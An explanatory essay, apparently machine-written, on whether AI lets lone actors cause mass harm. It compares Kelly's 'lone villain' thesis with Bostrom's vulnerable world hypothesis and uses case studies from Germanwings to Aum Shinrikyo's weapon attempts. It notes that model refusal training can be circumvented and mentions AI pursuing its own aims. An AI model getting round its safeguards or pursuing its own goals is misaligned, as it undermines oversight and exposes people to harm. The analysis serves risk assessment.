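# How much harm one person can do: helpers, supply chains and social institutions as limits, and what AI changes

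## The dispute and the terms needed to judge it

Writers on technology and security disagree about how much harm one person can do and whether that amount is growing. Some hold that powerful tools need many people to build, supply and run them, and that those people can refuse or raise the alarm. Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of Wired, stated this view bluntly in *Myth of the Lone Villain*, a 2012 essay on his blog, The Technium. He has since revised the essay to address artificial intelligence (AI). Other writers think that technology, especially AI, is removing the need for those people.

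Kelly begins with the evil genius of Hollywood films, who invents a weapon in a hidden base and threatens to wipe out much of humanity. He argues that nobody could run the base alone, let alone the weapon, because keeping even three computers and a network going is hard for one person. He then offers what he calls a theorem: "The power of an individual to kill others has not increased over time." On his account, someone working alone today can kill no more people than someone working alone 200 or 2,000 years ago. The claim is a generalization from the historical record, not a result derived from premises. Kelly finds a ceiling in the hundreds of deaths and gives two reasons why it should hold.

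The first reason is that people are hard to kill, and killing more of them at once is more complex and so takes more cooperation. The second is that needing more cooperation brings more resistance. Any extra engineer or financier may refuse, so a killer who needs more people also has more trouble recruiting them. Kelly applies this to a rogue scientist with an engineered disease, who would have to keep testing it without dying of it or killing his family. Kelly thinks that takes many clever people and a good deal of money, both of which bring pressure against the plan. He adds that societies remove the dangers from a technology as it spreads, with rules about where people may build, store or use it.

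Kelly's generalization is about the past, so anyone can check it, though at first he had not. In the earlier text of the essay, he wrote that proper research would mean going through news reports of mass murders, that he hadn't done this, and that readers should email him any counterexample. The revised text relies on Wikipedia's list of rampage killers. His reasons for the generalization are the basis for extending it to the future. If a shortage of willing helpers has held lone killers back, the record is a good guide only for as long as they still need helpers. Kelly leaves some room for that to change when he writes that nobody can make complex technology without the infrastructure of a society, "at least in the beginning".

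### Easy nukes

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines a world in which it takes very few people to cause mass destruction. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, but building a bomb turned out to require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very difficult and expensive to produce. Bostrom supposes instead that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, a piece of metal and some glass, a scenario he calls "easy nukes". In this scenario, Szilard can't persuade his colleagues to keep quiet without telling them why. If the government bans nuclear physics, students wonder about the reason, and some of them work it out. The authorities try to confiscate the world's glass, but pieces of it remain for a long time, and meanwhile people with grudges destroy cities. Bostrom thinks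 it was luck that nuclear bombs turned out to be hard to make.

The story depends on there being people who would use such a weapon, and Bostrom's argument that they exist is statistical. Human motives vary so much that for almost any act, however self-defeating, some small fraction of people would choose it, whether from hatred, delusion or curiosity about what would happen. In a population of billions, even a tiny fraction is many people. Bostrom calls those who would destroy civilization even at great harm to themselves the "apocalyptic residual".

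The expected number of attackers is the population, times the share of people who have the means, times the share of those people who have the motive. In an invented example, one person in ten million has the motive, which makes 800 people in a world of eight billion. If only one person in a hundred thousand has the means, and means and motive are unrelated, the expected number with both is 0.008, so probably nobody has both. If everyone has the means, the expected number rises to 800, even though nobody's motives have changed.

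But means and motive may well be related. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, thinks people who have one tend to lack the other, because a person able to release a plague probably has a doctorate, a promising career and a lot to lose. If so, the true figure today is even lower than the multiplication gives. Amodei fears that AI will break this pattern by giving disturbed loners an expert's skill. He thinks the best objection to his view is that such people may lack the patience for a project of many months, or may not want to kill in that way. He calls this flimsy protection, and on the arithmetic above it would have to discourage nearly all of the 800.

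Bostrom's hypothesis is more general than the nuclear story. It holds that if technology keeps developing, some set of capabilities will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world first leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from acting illegally, there is no dependable way to solve global coordination problems, and people's motives vary widely. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. He argues only that it would be unreasonable to feel confident that the hypothesis is false.

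The more a weapon destroys, the harder it can be to make and still count as this sort of danger. Bostrom compares two projects that each take five semi-skilled people a year. If the result is one bulky nuclear device of a few kilotons, most cities would probably survive, and the world might not qualify as vulnerable. If the result is a disease that could kill billions from a single release, it would. Bostrom worries about destruction within reach of individuals or small groups, such as these teams of five, which is a looser condition than Kelly's person working alone.

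Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, had raised a similar alarm in Kelly's magazine almost twenty years earlier. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) warned that genetics, nanotechnology and robotics would not need large facilities or rare raw materials, so knowledge alone would enable individuals to cause mass destruction.

Kelly says that the more powerful a technology is, the more people it takes to operate, which is true of nuclear weapons. Bostrom says that nothing guarantees this will be true of the next powerful technology. Strictly speaking, the two claims are compatible. Because Bostrom is talking about inventions that nobody has made yet, the record of past attacks can't refute him, and his thought experiment is no evidence that such an invention is coming.

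The economist Robin Hanson made roughly that point in "Vulnerable World Hypothesis", a 2018 post on his blog, Overcoming Bias. Many people in the technology world were saying that guns, germs, hacking and the like let ever smaller groups do ever more damage, but Hanson had not seen a data series showing this trend. He quotes Kelly in support, and Anders Sandberg, then Bostrom's colleague at Oxford, who had looked at an index of how many people different weapons could in theory kill. The index climbs faster than exponentially up to the hydrogen bomb. Per dollar, however, Sandberg found an assault rifle and a nuclear weapon about equal, and the heavier weapons need big support teams. He found no strong trend in the damage that small actors do. A commenter objected that thieves don't pay for the weapon or the team. This is a fair objection, and it means that a count of the people who built a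 weapon can overstate how many an attacker needs.

The security expert Bruce Schneier (2017) takes the opposite view from Kelly. In *Are We Becoming More Moral Faster Than We're Becoming More Dangerous?*, he argues that one attacker, or a small group, can cause more destruction than ever before because guns, explosives and malicious software have all become more powerful. His argument is about what the tools can do, while Hanson and Sandberg asked what people have done with them. Both could be right if attackers are held back by something other than the limits of their tools.

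### The same mechanism, the opposite conclusion

For Kelly that something is the need for other people. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-run effects of AI, starts from the same place and ends up alarmed. Katja Grace, with Nathan Young and Josh Hart, set out the argument in 2024 in AI Impacts' *Arguments for AI x-risk from catastrophic tools* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk, a threat to humanity's survival or its whole future). It runs in five steps:

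1. Large projects have so far needed the labor of many people.
2. This holds back any project that most people would not work on, and it holds back even more a project that others would work to end.
3. Projects to cause great destruction, genocide for example, are of both sorts, and so have been at a disadvantage.
4. AI will let large projects go ahead with very little human labor, and hence with the cooperation of very few people.
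5. So AI will make it easier to carry out a project to destroy the world, and will raise the chance that one succeeds.

The first three steps restate Kelly's two reasons. Kelly concludes that the world is fairly safe, but AI Impacts treats that safety as a side effect of a labor shortage, and in step 4 that shortage ends. Anyone who finds Kelly persuasive about the past therefore has some reason to worry about the future. In his revised essay, Kelly grants that AI might replace the hundreds of people a villain would need, but replies that society will have the same AI to use against the villain.

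AI Impacts lists one counterargument, which is serious. The five steps describe an effect without indicating its size, so a rise in the chance of catastrophe from one in a billion to two in a billion would satisfy step 5. There is also a gap around step 3, because the fact that destructive projects have lacked workers doesn't show that workers were what they lacked most. Bostrom's account of why nuclear bombs are hard to make is about plutonium and uranium, which a villain with a thousand tireless assistants would still have to obtain.

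Step 2 contains two obstacles: people who won't join the project and people who would work to end it. AI could directly replace those who won't join, but it affects opponents only indirectly. Opponents often hear of a project from someone inside it, so a project with fewer insiders is harder to oppose.

Grace (2026) has since put the underlying idea more generally in *AI*, pointing out that thinking used to come only from human brains and so was spread fairly evenly, one brain's worth to each person. The head of a large company might direct a million times as much, but the employees keep part of their thinking for themselves and use it to look after their own interests. Kelly's second reason depends on that private share, because an engineer uses it to wonder what the machine is for. With AI, a few people could command a great deal of thinking without anyone in the workforce having such a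 share. (Grace's larger worry is that most of the new thinking will serve the aims of the AI systems themselves, which is a different problem.) Companies do train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but Amodei concedes that users can get around the training of any model.

AI might change more than labor. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, lists misuse risks that include AI giving its users weapons expertise as well as a large workforce, and helping them evade surveillance. It also makes the same point as AI Impacts, that a bad actor depends less on other people as machines take over more real-world actions. Any of these effects could turn out large while the others stay small.

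### The terms

Much of the disagreement comes from using words loosely, especially "alone". A *lone actor* is one person who plans and carries out an act without accomplices who know about it. A *helper* is anyone whose work a project needs, whether or not they know its purpose. A lone actor can therefore have many helpers, such as the driver who delivers a parcel or the technician who keeps a rented server running. Helpers can only refuse what they know about, so there may be far fewer people in a position to object than there are helpers.

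*Large-scale harm* means at least 1,000 deaths or billions of dollars in damage. The death threshold is just above Kelly's ceiling, which is in the hundreds, so a clear case of one person passing it would contradict his rule. It is far below Bostrom's 15 percent of humanity, which is more than a billion people. The definition also counts economic damage because an attack on computers could ruin companies without killing anyone, and Kelly's rule covers only killing. A *base rate* is how often a kind of event has happened in the past. Assessors use it as the starting point for an estimate.

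A *chokepoint* is a supplier or service that a project cannot easily do without and that could refuse to serve it. *Social control* means the ways other people, from family to police, notice, discourage, refuse or stop a harmful act.

For AI, the central term is *uplift*, which means how much more a person achieves with an AI system than with the tools they had before. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) defines harmful uplift as the advantage a determined user gains from AI over what public documents, search engines and ordinary software provide. By that definition, a chatbot that recites a dangerous-sounding textbook page gives no uplift to someone who could have opened the textbook. The paper also objects that the leading AI companies have all promised to watch for something like uplift, but use such different tasks and criteria that their results can't be compared.

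An *AI agent* is an AI system that uses software tools to carry out tasks with many steps, with little or no supervision. It is the closest AI equivalent of the workforce in step 4. *Tacit knowledge* is practical skill learned by doing, which written instructions convey poorly. It is the main reason to doubt that a system that mostly produces text can turn a novice into an expert. An *open-weight model* is an AI model whose files anyone can download and run without the developer's involvement. A company that runs its own model is a possible chokepoint because it can refuse or report customers, but it loses that power over anyone who downloads the files once they are public.

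### Three limits and two kinds of actor

Three limits stand between a person and large-scale harm: helpers, supplies and social control. Kelly groups them together as social pressure, and they do overlap, since a supplier is a kind of helper and either may call the police. But each can fail without the others. Easy nukes are so frightening because all three fail at once: the bomber needs no one's help, the parts are in every house, and a neighbor would notice little of the work. A real technology need not weaken all three. An AI agent that replaced every programmer in a project would remove the need for those helpers but would not make supplies any easier to get. Whether that made harm more likely would depend on which limits had been preventing it.

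It also depends on who the person is. An outsider without an organization faces all three limits. Someone who already commands an institution, such as a head of state or a general, has most of the supplies and may control the police. The main remaining limit is the need for helpers to carry out orders. Amodei writes that today's autocracies can be only so repressive because they need people to do the repressing, and there are things many people won't do. An AI workforce would weaken that limit, and Amodei thinks the use of AI to seize power is probably substantially more worrying than the lone attacker. Kelly mentions Hitler and Mao only to point out that they had many helpers, which is true but is also a reason to ask what would happen if such people needed fewer.

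To settle any part of this dispute for a particular kind of harm, an assessor needs to answer seven questions. Their order matters because the assessor can't tell what AI adds without knowing what stopped people before AI.

1. What have lone actors done so far, and how often?
2. How many helpers would the act need, how many of them would learn its purpose, and would those people refuse?
3. Which materials, equipment and services must other people supply, and is any supplier a chokepoint?
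4. Who would notice the preparations, and could they step in before it was too late?
5. How much of the missing skill can AI supply, and how much of the missing labor?
6. Which of these answers change if the person already commands an institution?
7. How likely is the harm, given all of the above, and which limit would it pay most to strengthen?

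## Start with what lone attackers have done

In the revised essay on The Technium, Kelly describes two checks of his theorem. He asked weapons experts how many enemies one person could kill with a weapon that needs only one operator, and they said several hundred. He also consulted a long list of rampage killers and reports that none killed more than 100 people. The second result is wrong, since at least three people appear to have killed more than 100 in a single act on their own. This is still consistent with the theorem, which allows for several hundred deaths, and there is no well-documented case of anyone killing 300 that way.

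The table gives some of the deadliest lone attacks for each method. The figures leave out the attacker's own death.

| Method | Attack | People killed |
|---|---|---|
| Crashing an airliner | EgyptAir Flight 990, Atlantic Ocean, 1999 | 216 |
| Arson | Subway train, Daegu, South Korea, 2003 | 192 |
| Crashing an airliner | Germanwings Flight 9525, French Alps, 2015 | 149 |
| Driving into a crowd | Nice, France, 2016 | 86 |
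| Explosives | Dockside, Bremerhaven, Germany, 1875 | about 80 |
| Bomb and guns | Oslo and Utøya, Norway, 2011 | 77 |
| Guns | Las Vegas, United States, 2017 | 60 |
| Poison | Sweets from a shop, Punjab, Pakistan, 2016 | at least 33 |
| Knives | Care home, Sagamihara, Japan, 2016 | 19 |

The cases at the top of the table are not all clear examples of harm done by one person. American investigators attributed the EgyptAir crash to the relief first officer's handling of the controls but could not determine why he acted as he did, and Egypt blamed a mechanical fault. In Daegu one man lit the fire, but most of the victims were on a second train, which pulled in beside the burning one and stayed there with its doors shut. A French court convicted associates of the driver in Nice of terrorist conspiracy, so he may not strictly have been a lone actor.

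Some well-known attacks don't belong in the table. The 1995 Oklahoma City bombing killed 168 people, but Timothy McVeigh had an accomplice. An organized cult, Aum Shinrikyo, carried out the nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway that year. Air India Flight 171 crashed in 2025 and killed 260 people, and some American officials suspect the captain. IANS reported in *AI-171 probe in final stage, report being finalised under international rules* (2026) that the Indian inquiry was still unfinished in September 2026, so the crash shouldn't be counted as deliberate yet. Even if it was deliberate, the toll would be in Kelly's range.

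According to the theorem, the number has also not grown. The best evidence for this in the table is the oldest case, from 1875, when a swindler tried to ship a time bomb out of Bremerhaven to sink a steamer for the insurance. The bomb went off early on the dock and killed about as many people as the Norwegian attacker did in 2011 or the truck driver in Nice five years later. There is little trend over those 140 years, which matches what Sandberg found for small actors generally. Nobody has comparable figures for 200 years ago, let alone 2,000, so the theorem's claim about those earlier periods is a guess.

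Kelly's first reason for the ceiling is that people are hard to kill. This isn't quite right, because the difficulty depends on the situation as well as the weapon. Historians credit Vasily Blokhin, the chief executioner of the Soviet secret police, with using pistols to shoot several thousand Polish prisoners in the spring of 1940. Guards brought him the prisoners one at a time, and nobody was coming to stop him. A lone gunman may have a weapon adequate for thousands of deaths, but his victims run, hide and fight back, and the police arrive.

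### People who already had the means

Passengers can't escape a pilot who decides to crash the plane. On March 24, 2015, the captain of a Germanwings flight from Barcelona to Düsseldorf left the cockpit, and the first officer, Andreas Lubitz, locked him out and flew the plane into a mountain. The captain couldn't get back in because airlines had strengthened cockpit doors after September 11, 2001, to keep hijackers out. Doctors had judged Lubitz unfit to work, but he had hidden this from his employer. After the crash, European regulators advised airlines to have two people in the cockpit at all times.

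A great many people helped Lubitz by building and fueling the plane, training him and clearing him for takeoff, and none of them had a reason to refuse. Kelly's point about the difficulty of finding willing helpers doesn't apply here, because Lubitz didn't need to recruit anyone. An airline had assembled the people and the plane for an ordinary purpose and then put him in charge of them, so the number of deaths depended on how many seats the plane had.

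The anthrax letters of 2001 probably had a similar origin. Someone mailed anthrax spores to news organizations and two United States senators, killing five people and making 17 others ill. The Justice Department concluded in 2010 that Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the Army's biodefense laboratory in Maryland, had acted alone, using spores from a batch he was responsible for. Ivins had killed himself in 2008, before prosecutors could charge him, so no court tested the case. A National Research Council committee found in 2011 that the scientific evidence alone was not enough to determine where the spores came from.

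The anthrax letters killed far fewer people than the man who set fire to the subway train in Daegu, even though their sender, if the Justice Department was right, was an expert with a government laboratory at his disposal. That is weak evidence that biological attacks are hard, because a death toll depends on what the attacker wanted as well as what he could do. Some of the letters told the reader to take penicillin, which someone trying to kill as many people as possible would not write. The economic harm was out of proportion to the deaths, with decontamination of the buildings alone costing hundreds of millions of dollars.

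Neither man had to find helpers or supplies, because his employer had already done that work and trusted him with the result before he formed any plan. An assessor who considers only what an outsider could build will miss insiders like them.

### Lone attackers compared with groups

The Institute for Economics & Peace's *Global Terrorism Index 2026* reports that lone attackers committed 93 percent of the deadly terrorist attacks in Western countries during the past five years, and that they succeeded at three times the rate of people who worked in pairs or larger groups. These figures are mostly about the number of attacks, so they are weaker evidence against Kelly than they may seem. Terrorists killed 57 people in the West in 2025, about 1 percent of the 5,582 they killed worldwide, and four organizations accounted for roughly 70 percent of those 5,582 deaths.

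Groups carry out the deadliest attacks. The worst attack of 2025 killed 120 people, and the worst of 2023, the Hamas-led assault on Israel, killed more than 1,100. No lone attacker has killed 1,000 people, but that assault and the September 11 attacks each killed more than that.

Lone attackers' higher success rate may also be overstated. A loner who loses interest may leave no trace, so the abandoned plan isn't counted as a failure, whereas members of a group that gives up may talk. But some of the advantage is probably real, because police rely heavily on informants and intercepted messages between plotters, and these methods are less useful against someone with no accomplices.

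That would explain an odd result about the United States. *Deadlier in the U.S.?* (Brian Phillips, 2015) compared terrorist attacks in fifteen developed countries from 1970 to 2010. Attacks by organizations tended to be far more lethal than other attacks, except in the United States, where lone attackers were generally deadlier. Phillips attributes the exception to strong American counterterrorism, which makes it hard for groups to organize. This is close to Kelly's idea that more cooperation brings more resistance, except that the resistance comes from the police rather than from reluctant recruits.

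The criminologists Turner, Chermak and Freilich (2021) got a similar result from 230 fatal extremist attacks in the United States. For every death that a lone attacker caused, members of formal and informal groups caused a little over 0.6, and people acting together without a clear group caused 0.4. Most of these differences were marginal. The gap was much wider when the researchers counted injuries as well as deaths. For every casualty that a lone attacker caused, groups then caused about 0.3 and people without a clear group about 0.2. The direction of the differences stayed the same without September 11 and without Oklahoma City.

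However, the analysis can't answer Kelly's question of whether cooperation lets people do more damage, because the researchers adjusted for the type of weapon and the number of attackers. Those adjustments make sense if the aim is to compare the people, but they remove the advantages a group offers, which are more attackers and better weapons.

Averages are also a poor guide to the worst case. The sociologist Ramón Spaaij assembled data on 88 lone terrorists who carried out 198 attacks in fifteen Western countries between 1968 and 2010. The Norwegian attack came in 2011 and was deadlier than any attack Spaaij had recorded. An article in War on the Rocks pointed out that including that one man would have shifted the patterns in the data.

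### Whom to count

Kelly suspects that his rule also applies to teams if you divide the deaths by the number of people involved. He estimates "at most 150" deaths per hijacker for September 11, and about one death per worker on the Manhattan Project, the American program that built the atomic bombs. Both figures are roughly right, but they depend heavily on who is counted.

| Deaths | People counted | Number | Deaths per person |
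|---|---|---|---|
| September 11: 2,977 | The hijackers | 19 | 157 |
| September 11: 2,977 | The hijackers and, say, 100 planners and supporters | 119 | 25 |
| Atomic bombs: 110,000–210,000 | Manhattan Project staff at its peak | 130,000 | 0.8–1.6 |
| Atomic bombs: 110,000–210,000 | Everyone who worked on it at some time | about 500,000 | 0.2–0.4 |
| Atomic bombs: 110,000–210,000 | Those aboard the two planes that dropped the bombs | 25 | 4,400–8,400 |

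The range for the bombs covers the usual estimates of deaths by the end of 1945. Kelly's own range of 100,000 to 400,000 gives between 0.8 and 3.1 deaths per worker. The figure of 100 supporters for the hijackers is invented to show how quickly the ratio falls.

By contrast, Grey and Segerie (2025) argue in *The AI Risk Spectrum* that technology increases the harm each person can do. They say a person in the Stone Age could perhaps harm five people with a rock, and someone with a bomb a few hundred years ago could harm 100. In 1945, with a nuclear weapon, "one person could harm 250,000 people". Their figure isn't directly comparable with Kelly's because it counts people harmed, not killed, but that explains only a small part of the gap of five orders of magnitude. The main reason is that Kelly divides the deaths among everyone who built the weapon, while Grey and Segerie attribute all the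 harm to whoever uses it.

Other writers count the same way as Grey and Segerie. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) argues that one person with the right resources could trigger a global catastrophe with nuclear weapons or an engineered plague. It counts two such people for nuclear war. For a plague, it counts 2,755 people and families who could pay if the scientists and equipment cost a billion dollars. That count leaves out the hired scientists, although any of them could refuse or call the police.

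In *Omniviolence Is Coming and the World Isn't Ready* (2019), an essay in the magazine Nautilus, Phil Torres argues that it takes fewer and fewer people to kill a given number. His main example, from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, is three people sending ten million tiny armed drones to attack New York. If a tenth of the drones each killed one person, three people would have killed a million. Nobody has done anything like this, and the count of three includes only the people who program and launch the drones, not those at the factory that would have to make ten million weapons and sell them to strangers.

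An assessor needs to know how many people's cooperation an attacker still needs from his current position, and neither way of counting shows this. Lubitz, for example, needed only the captain to leave the cockpit. An average can't show what one person could do, because a half-built atomic bomb kills nobody, however many thousands have worked on it, while a finished one is as deadly in a thief's hands as in an air force's. Assigning every death to the last person in the chain ignores the people he needed to get the weapon. Someone who wants to build a nuclear weapon needs the cooperation of its builders. Once a bomb has been built, they can no longer refuse, and the attacker depends instead on the guards, the crew and the officers with the codes.

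This also weakens Kelly's rule as a forecast, because a tool that took many people to make can eventually be used by one person.

### Harm that grows without more helpers

Except for arson, the attacks described so far all end when the attacker stops or soon afterward. A fire spreads by itself as long as it has fuel, which may be why arson ranks so high among methods that need no skill. Software and disease can spread further because they copy themselves, and each copy can make more, so the harm can grow without more work from the attacker.

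In November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program that copied itself from computer to computer across the early internet. It destroyed no files, but it reinfected the same machines more often than Morris had expected, which slowed them down until many were useless. He and a friend sent out an anonymous message explaining how to stop it, but the network was so clogged that the message arrived too late.

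The usual figure for the Morris worm is 6,000 infected computers. The programmer Paul Graham, who was there when people came up with it, says that somebody guessed there were 60,000 computers on the internet and that the worm might have infected 10 percent of them. The US General Accounting Office estimated the damage at between $100,000 and $10 million. The range is wide enough to suggest that nobody knew the real figure, but even $10 million is far short of large-scale harm.

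Onel de Guzman, a former computing student in Manila, wrote the ILOVEYOU virus, which spread in May 2000 as an email attachment disguised as a love letter. When someone opened it, it overwrote files and mailed itself to everyone in that person's address book. It reached tens of millions of computers within days. De Guzman later said that he had wanted to steal passwords for internet access and had not expected the virus to spread around the world. Philippine prosecutors dropped the case because the country had no law against what he had done.

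Published estimates of the damage run from about $5 billion to $15 billion. The research firm Computer Economics estimated $8.75 billion. These figures are rough. Nobody counted the infected machines or surveyed a representative sample of their owners, so an estimate is typically a guess at the number of machines multiplied by a guess at the cost of each. Much of the total is lost working time, valued as if people could do nothing else that day and never caught up. Some is the pay of technicians whom companies would have paid anyway. Many of the numbers also came from security consultants, who had a commercial interest in high estimates. If the true cost was a tenth of the Computer Economics figure, it was $875 million.

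Still, a fifth of that figure would be $1.75 billion. So one person, using a program he wrote himself, has probably come close to the economic threshold for large-scale harm and may well have passed it. This doesn't contradict Kelly's theorem, which is about killing. But it weakens his reasoning about resistance, because de Guzman got millions of people to cooperate by tricking each of them into a single click.

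He also depended on things other people had built, above all an email program that many offices used. Grey and Segerie mention a more recent case, the faulty update that the security company CrowdStrike sent to its customers in 2024. The accident grounded flights, disrupted hospitals and banks, and cost more than $5 billion. The company's own distribution system delivered the update everywhere at once, so it didn't need to copy itself to spread.

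Neither Morris nor de Guzman could control his program once he had released it. That would deter an attacker with a particular target, but not someone who wanted to hurt as many people as possible. Neither program is known to have killed anyone. A contagious disease could copy itself and kill many people, which is why Bostrom thinks a single release could matter more than a small nuclear bomb.

One person can also get around the limit by provoking an institution that already has the helpers. On June 28, 1914, in Sarajevo, Gavrilo Princip shot Archduke Franz Ferdinand, the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne, and his wife. Within six weeks most of the great powers of Europe were at war, and by 1918 about 15 to 20 million people had died. Princip was not a lone actor, because he belonged to a team whose weapons came from Serbian officers, but one person could have fired those shots. Kelly's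 ratio would look absurd if it attributed all the war's deaths to Princip.

Gavrilo Princip, who shot the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne in Sarajevo in 1914, shouldn't be credited with the First World War. Austria-Hungary chose to send an ultimatum and then to attack, Germany promised its support, Russia mobilized, and tens of millions of soldiers obeyed. Many of these people could have refused. Sixteen years earlier, an Italian anarchist had stabbed to death Empress Elisabeth, the wife of the Austro-Hungarian emperor, and no war followed. Nor did war follow when lone anarchists killed a king of Italy and an American president around that time. The 1914 assassination led to war because of what governments were then ready to do, which no assassin could have brought about.

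An attacker therefore can't count on this route, but it still deserves attention. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. Grey and Segerie worry that armed forces may lose that kind of judgment as they rely more on AI for early warning. If so, it would take less to trigger a military response.

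### What a record without catastrophes can prove

No lone actor is known to have killed 1,000 people in a single act in the last 100 years. How reassuring is that?

Suppose the chance of such an attack is the same every year, call it *p*, and that one year doesn't affect the next. The chance of getting through a single year without one is 1 − *p*, and the chance of getting through 100 years is (1 − *p*)^100. The larger *p* is, the luckier a blank century would be. To find the point at which it would take one-in-twenty luck, set the expression equal to 0.05:

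(1 − *p*)^100 = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 0.0295

So the record is compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with a yearly chance of up to about 3 percent. This follows from a statistical shortcut called the rule of three. If something never happened in *n* trials, the 95 percent upper limit on its chance per trial is about 3/*n*. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

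A 3 percent chance each year adds up to a 60 percent chance of at least one such attack over 30 years. A century without an attack can't rule out a yearly chance that high, though the true figure may be much lower. Even if the yearly chance were 1 percent, the world would go a century without an attack more than a third of the time. To argue for a figure much lower than that, an assessor needs other evidence, such as a reason why the attack is hard.

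Counting attacks instead of years gives a tighter limit. None of the 198 attacks in Spaaij's data killed 1,000 people, so the rule of three puts the chance at no more than 1.5 percent per attack. But most of those attackers never tried to kill that many, so counting them as trials is a poor way to judge whether someone who did try could succeed.

The larger problem is the assumption that *p* stays constant. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) observes that no non-state actor has ever built a nuclear weapon. Eighty-one years have passed since 1945, so the rule of three gives *p* an upper limit of 3.7 percent a year. But the paper also notes that new capabilities typically get cheaper, and in its simple model very large organizations get them first and small ones only after a delay. If so, many of the years in which no non-state actor built a weapon fall within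 that delay, and they are little evidence of the risk after it ends.

AI could also change the conditions in more mundane ways. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* points out that one person can use a car as a weapon today and might be able to use a fleet of cars in the future. Twelve vehicles, each as deadly as the truck in Nice, would kill more than 1,000 people. This is an extreme case, since most vehicle attacks kill far fewer people than the one in Nice. But the attacker would need no new weapon or accomplice, only a way to drive twelve vehicles at once.

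An assessor who thinks that conditions changed recently has to restart the count from the change. If AI began to replace helpers two years ago, the relevant record is two years long. The shortcut fails for so short a record, because 3/2 is 150 percent, but the full formula still works. It gives an upper limit of 1 − 0.05^(1/2), or about 78 percent a year, so two years without an event rule out only very high annual probabilities.

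## Count the people whose help is needed and ask whether they would refuse

Kelly argues on The Technium that a killer needs helpers and that helpers resist, which is one reason to think the yearly risk is well below the 3 percent the record allows. Whether this holds for a given project depends on who the helpers are, so the assessor should start by listing them.

A headcount is of little use unless the assessor also knows, for each task, whether the project could replace the person doing it, whether that person would learn the project's purpose, and whether they would learn it in time to act. A truck driver who delivers a crate is easy to replace and may only learn what was in it from the news. A chemist who knows what the product is for and is the only one able to make the process work can stop the project by quitting.

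### Builders and users

The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people to build the atomic bomb, but most of them had consented only to a wartime job. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, divided the work so that people knew only what their own tasks required. At Oak Ridge, Tennessee, young women, many of them just out of high school, sat at panels and turned knobs to keep needles within range. They were separating uranium for the bomb, and most of them learned this only when the news of Hiroshima broke. Life magazine guessed in 1945 that a few dozen people had understood the whole project, and that perhaps a thousand others had known that it involved atoms.

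If that guess is about right, fewer than one helper in a hundred could have objected to the purpose. A few of them did. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Los Alamos laboratory in late 1944, after hearing that Germany had given up on a bomb, but the work continued. In July 1945 Szilard collected about 70 signatures at the project's Chicago laboratory on a petition asking President Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had refused publicly stated surrender terms, but Truman didn't see it before the bombing.

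By then the signers had almost no help left to withhold, because the bombs were practically finished. The 25 men aboard the two planes that dropped them needed mechanics, weather planes, an air base and an order from their superiors, but not the physicists who had changed their minds.

The assessor therefore needs two lists, one of the people who must help build the tool and one of those who must help use it. The more upkeep a working tool needs, the more its builders can still limit harm by refusing to help. A nuclear warhead needs specialists to service it, so its owner has to keep some of the builders willing to help, whereas a finished computer program can do damage after everyone who wrote it has quit.

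### Aum Shinrikyo

The Manhattan Project had a government and a popular war behind it, but Kelly's argument is about private villains. The best test of it is Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that attacked the Tokyo subway in 1995. Richard Danzig, a former US secretary of the navy, led a team that interviewed former members, some of them on death row. *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012) describes how the group tried to make weapons and why it mostly failed.

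Chizuo Matsumoto, a nearly blind acupuncturist, opened a yoga studio in Tokyo in 1984 and later took the name Shoko Asahara. He had about 1,300 followers in mid-1987 and about 4,000 at the end of 1989. *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, by the political scientist Philipp Bleek, puts the number in Japan at about 10,000 by 1995. The US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Global Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1995) puts worldwide membership at 40,000 to 60,000, with three times as many members in Russia as in Japan, and assets at more than $1 billion.

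Asahara also had scientists. Hideo Murai, who had studied astrophysics and done research at Kobe Steel, became his minister of science. Seiichi Endo, who had researched viruses as a graduate student at Kyoto University, ran the biological weapons program. Masami Tsuchiya had a master's degree in chemistry, and Tomomasa Nakagawa was a doctor.

The violence began inside the group. In 1988 a member drowned during a religious exercise, and the leaders secretly burned the body to avoid bad publicity. Early the next year, a friend of the dead man who had seen it happen decided to leave the group, and Asahara had him strangled. That November six members killed Tsutsumi Sakamoto, a lawyer who represented the families of followers, along with his wife and their one-year-old son. Asahara and 24 of his followers ran for parliament in February 1990. The campaign cost about $7 million, and Asahara got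 1,783 votes and concluded that ordinary people were not worth saving.

That spring the group tried to make botulinum toxin, a nerve poison that bacteria produce. Danzig's team estimates that it brewed as much as 450 metric tons of liquid. Members sprayed it from trucks near the parliament, the imperial palace, Narita airport and two American naval bases, but nobody fell ill or noticed. One member had already slipped into a tank of the liquid and nearly drowned, but showed no sign of poisoning. In 1993 the group sprayed anthrax bacteria from the roof of a building it owned in a residential part of Tokyo. Neighbors complained about the smell, but the bacteria were a harmless strain used for vaccines.

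The chemists did better. Tsuchiya made the nerve agent sarin in a laboratory. Asahara wanted two tons a day, and about 100 members built and ran a factory to produce it. The factory leaked, had a serious accident in July 1994 and closed that December without reaching full production. But the laboratory had made enough for an attack in June 1994 on a neighborhood in the city of Matsumoto, home to three judges who were about to rule on a land dispute involving the group.

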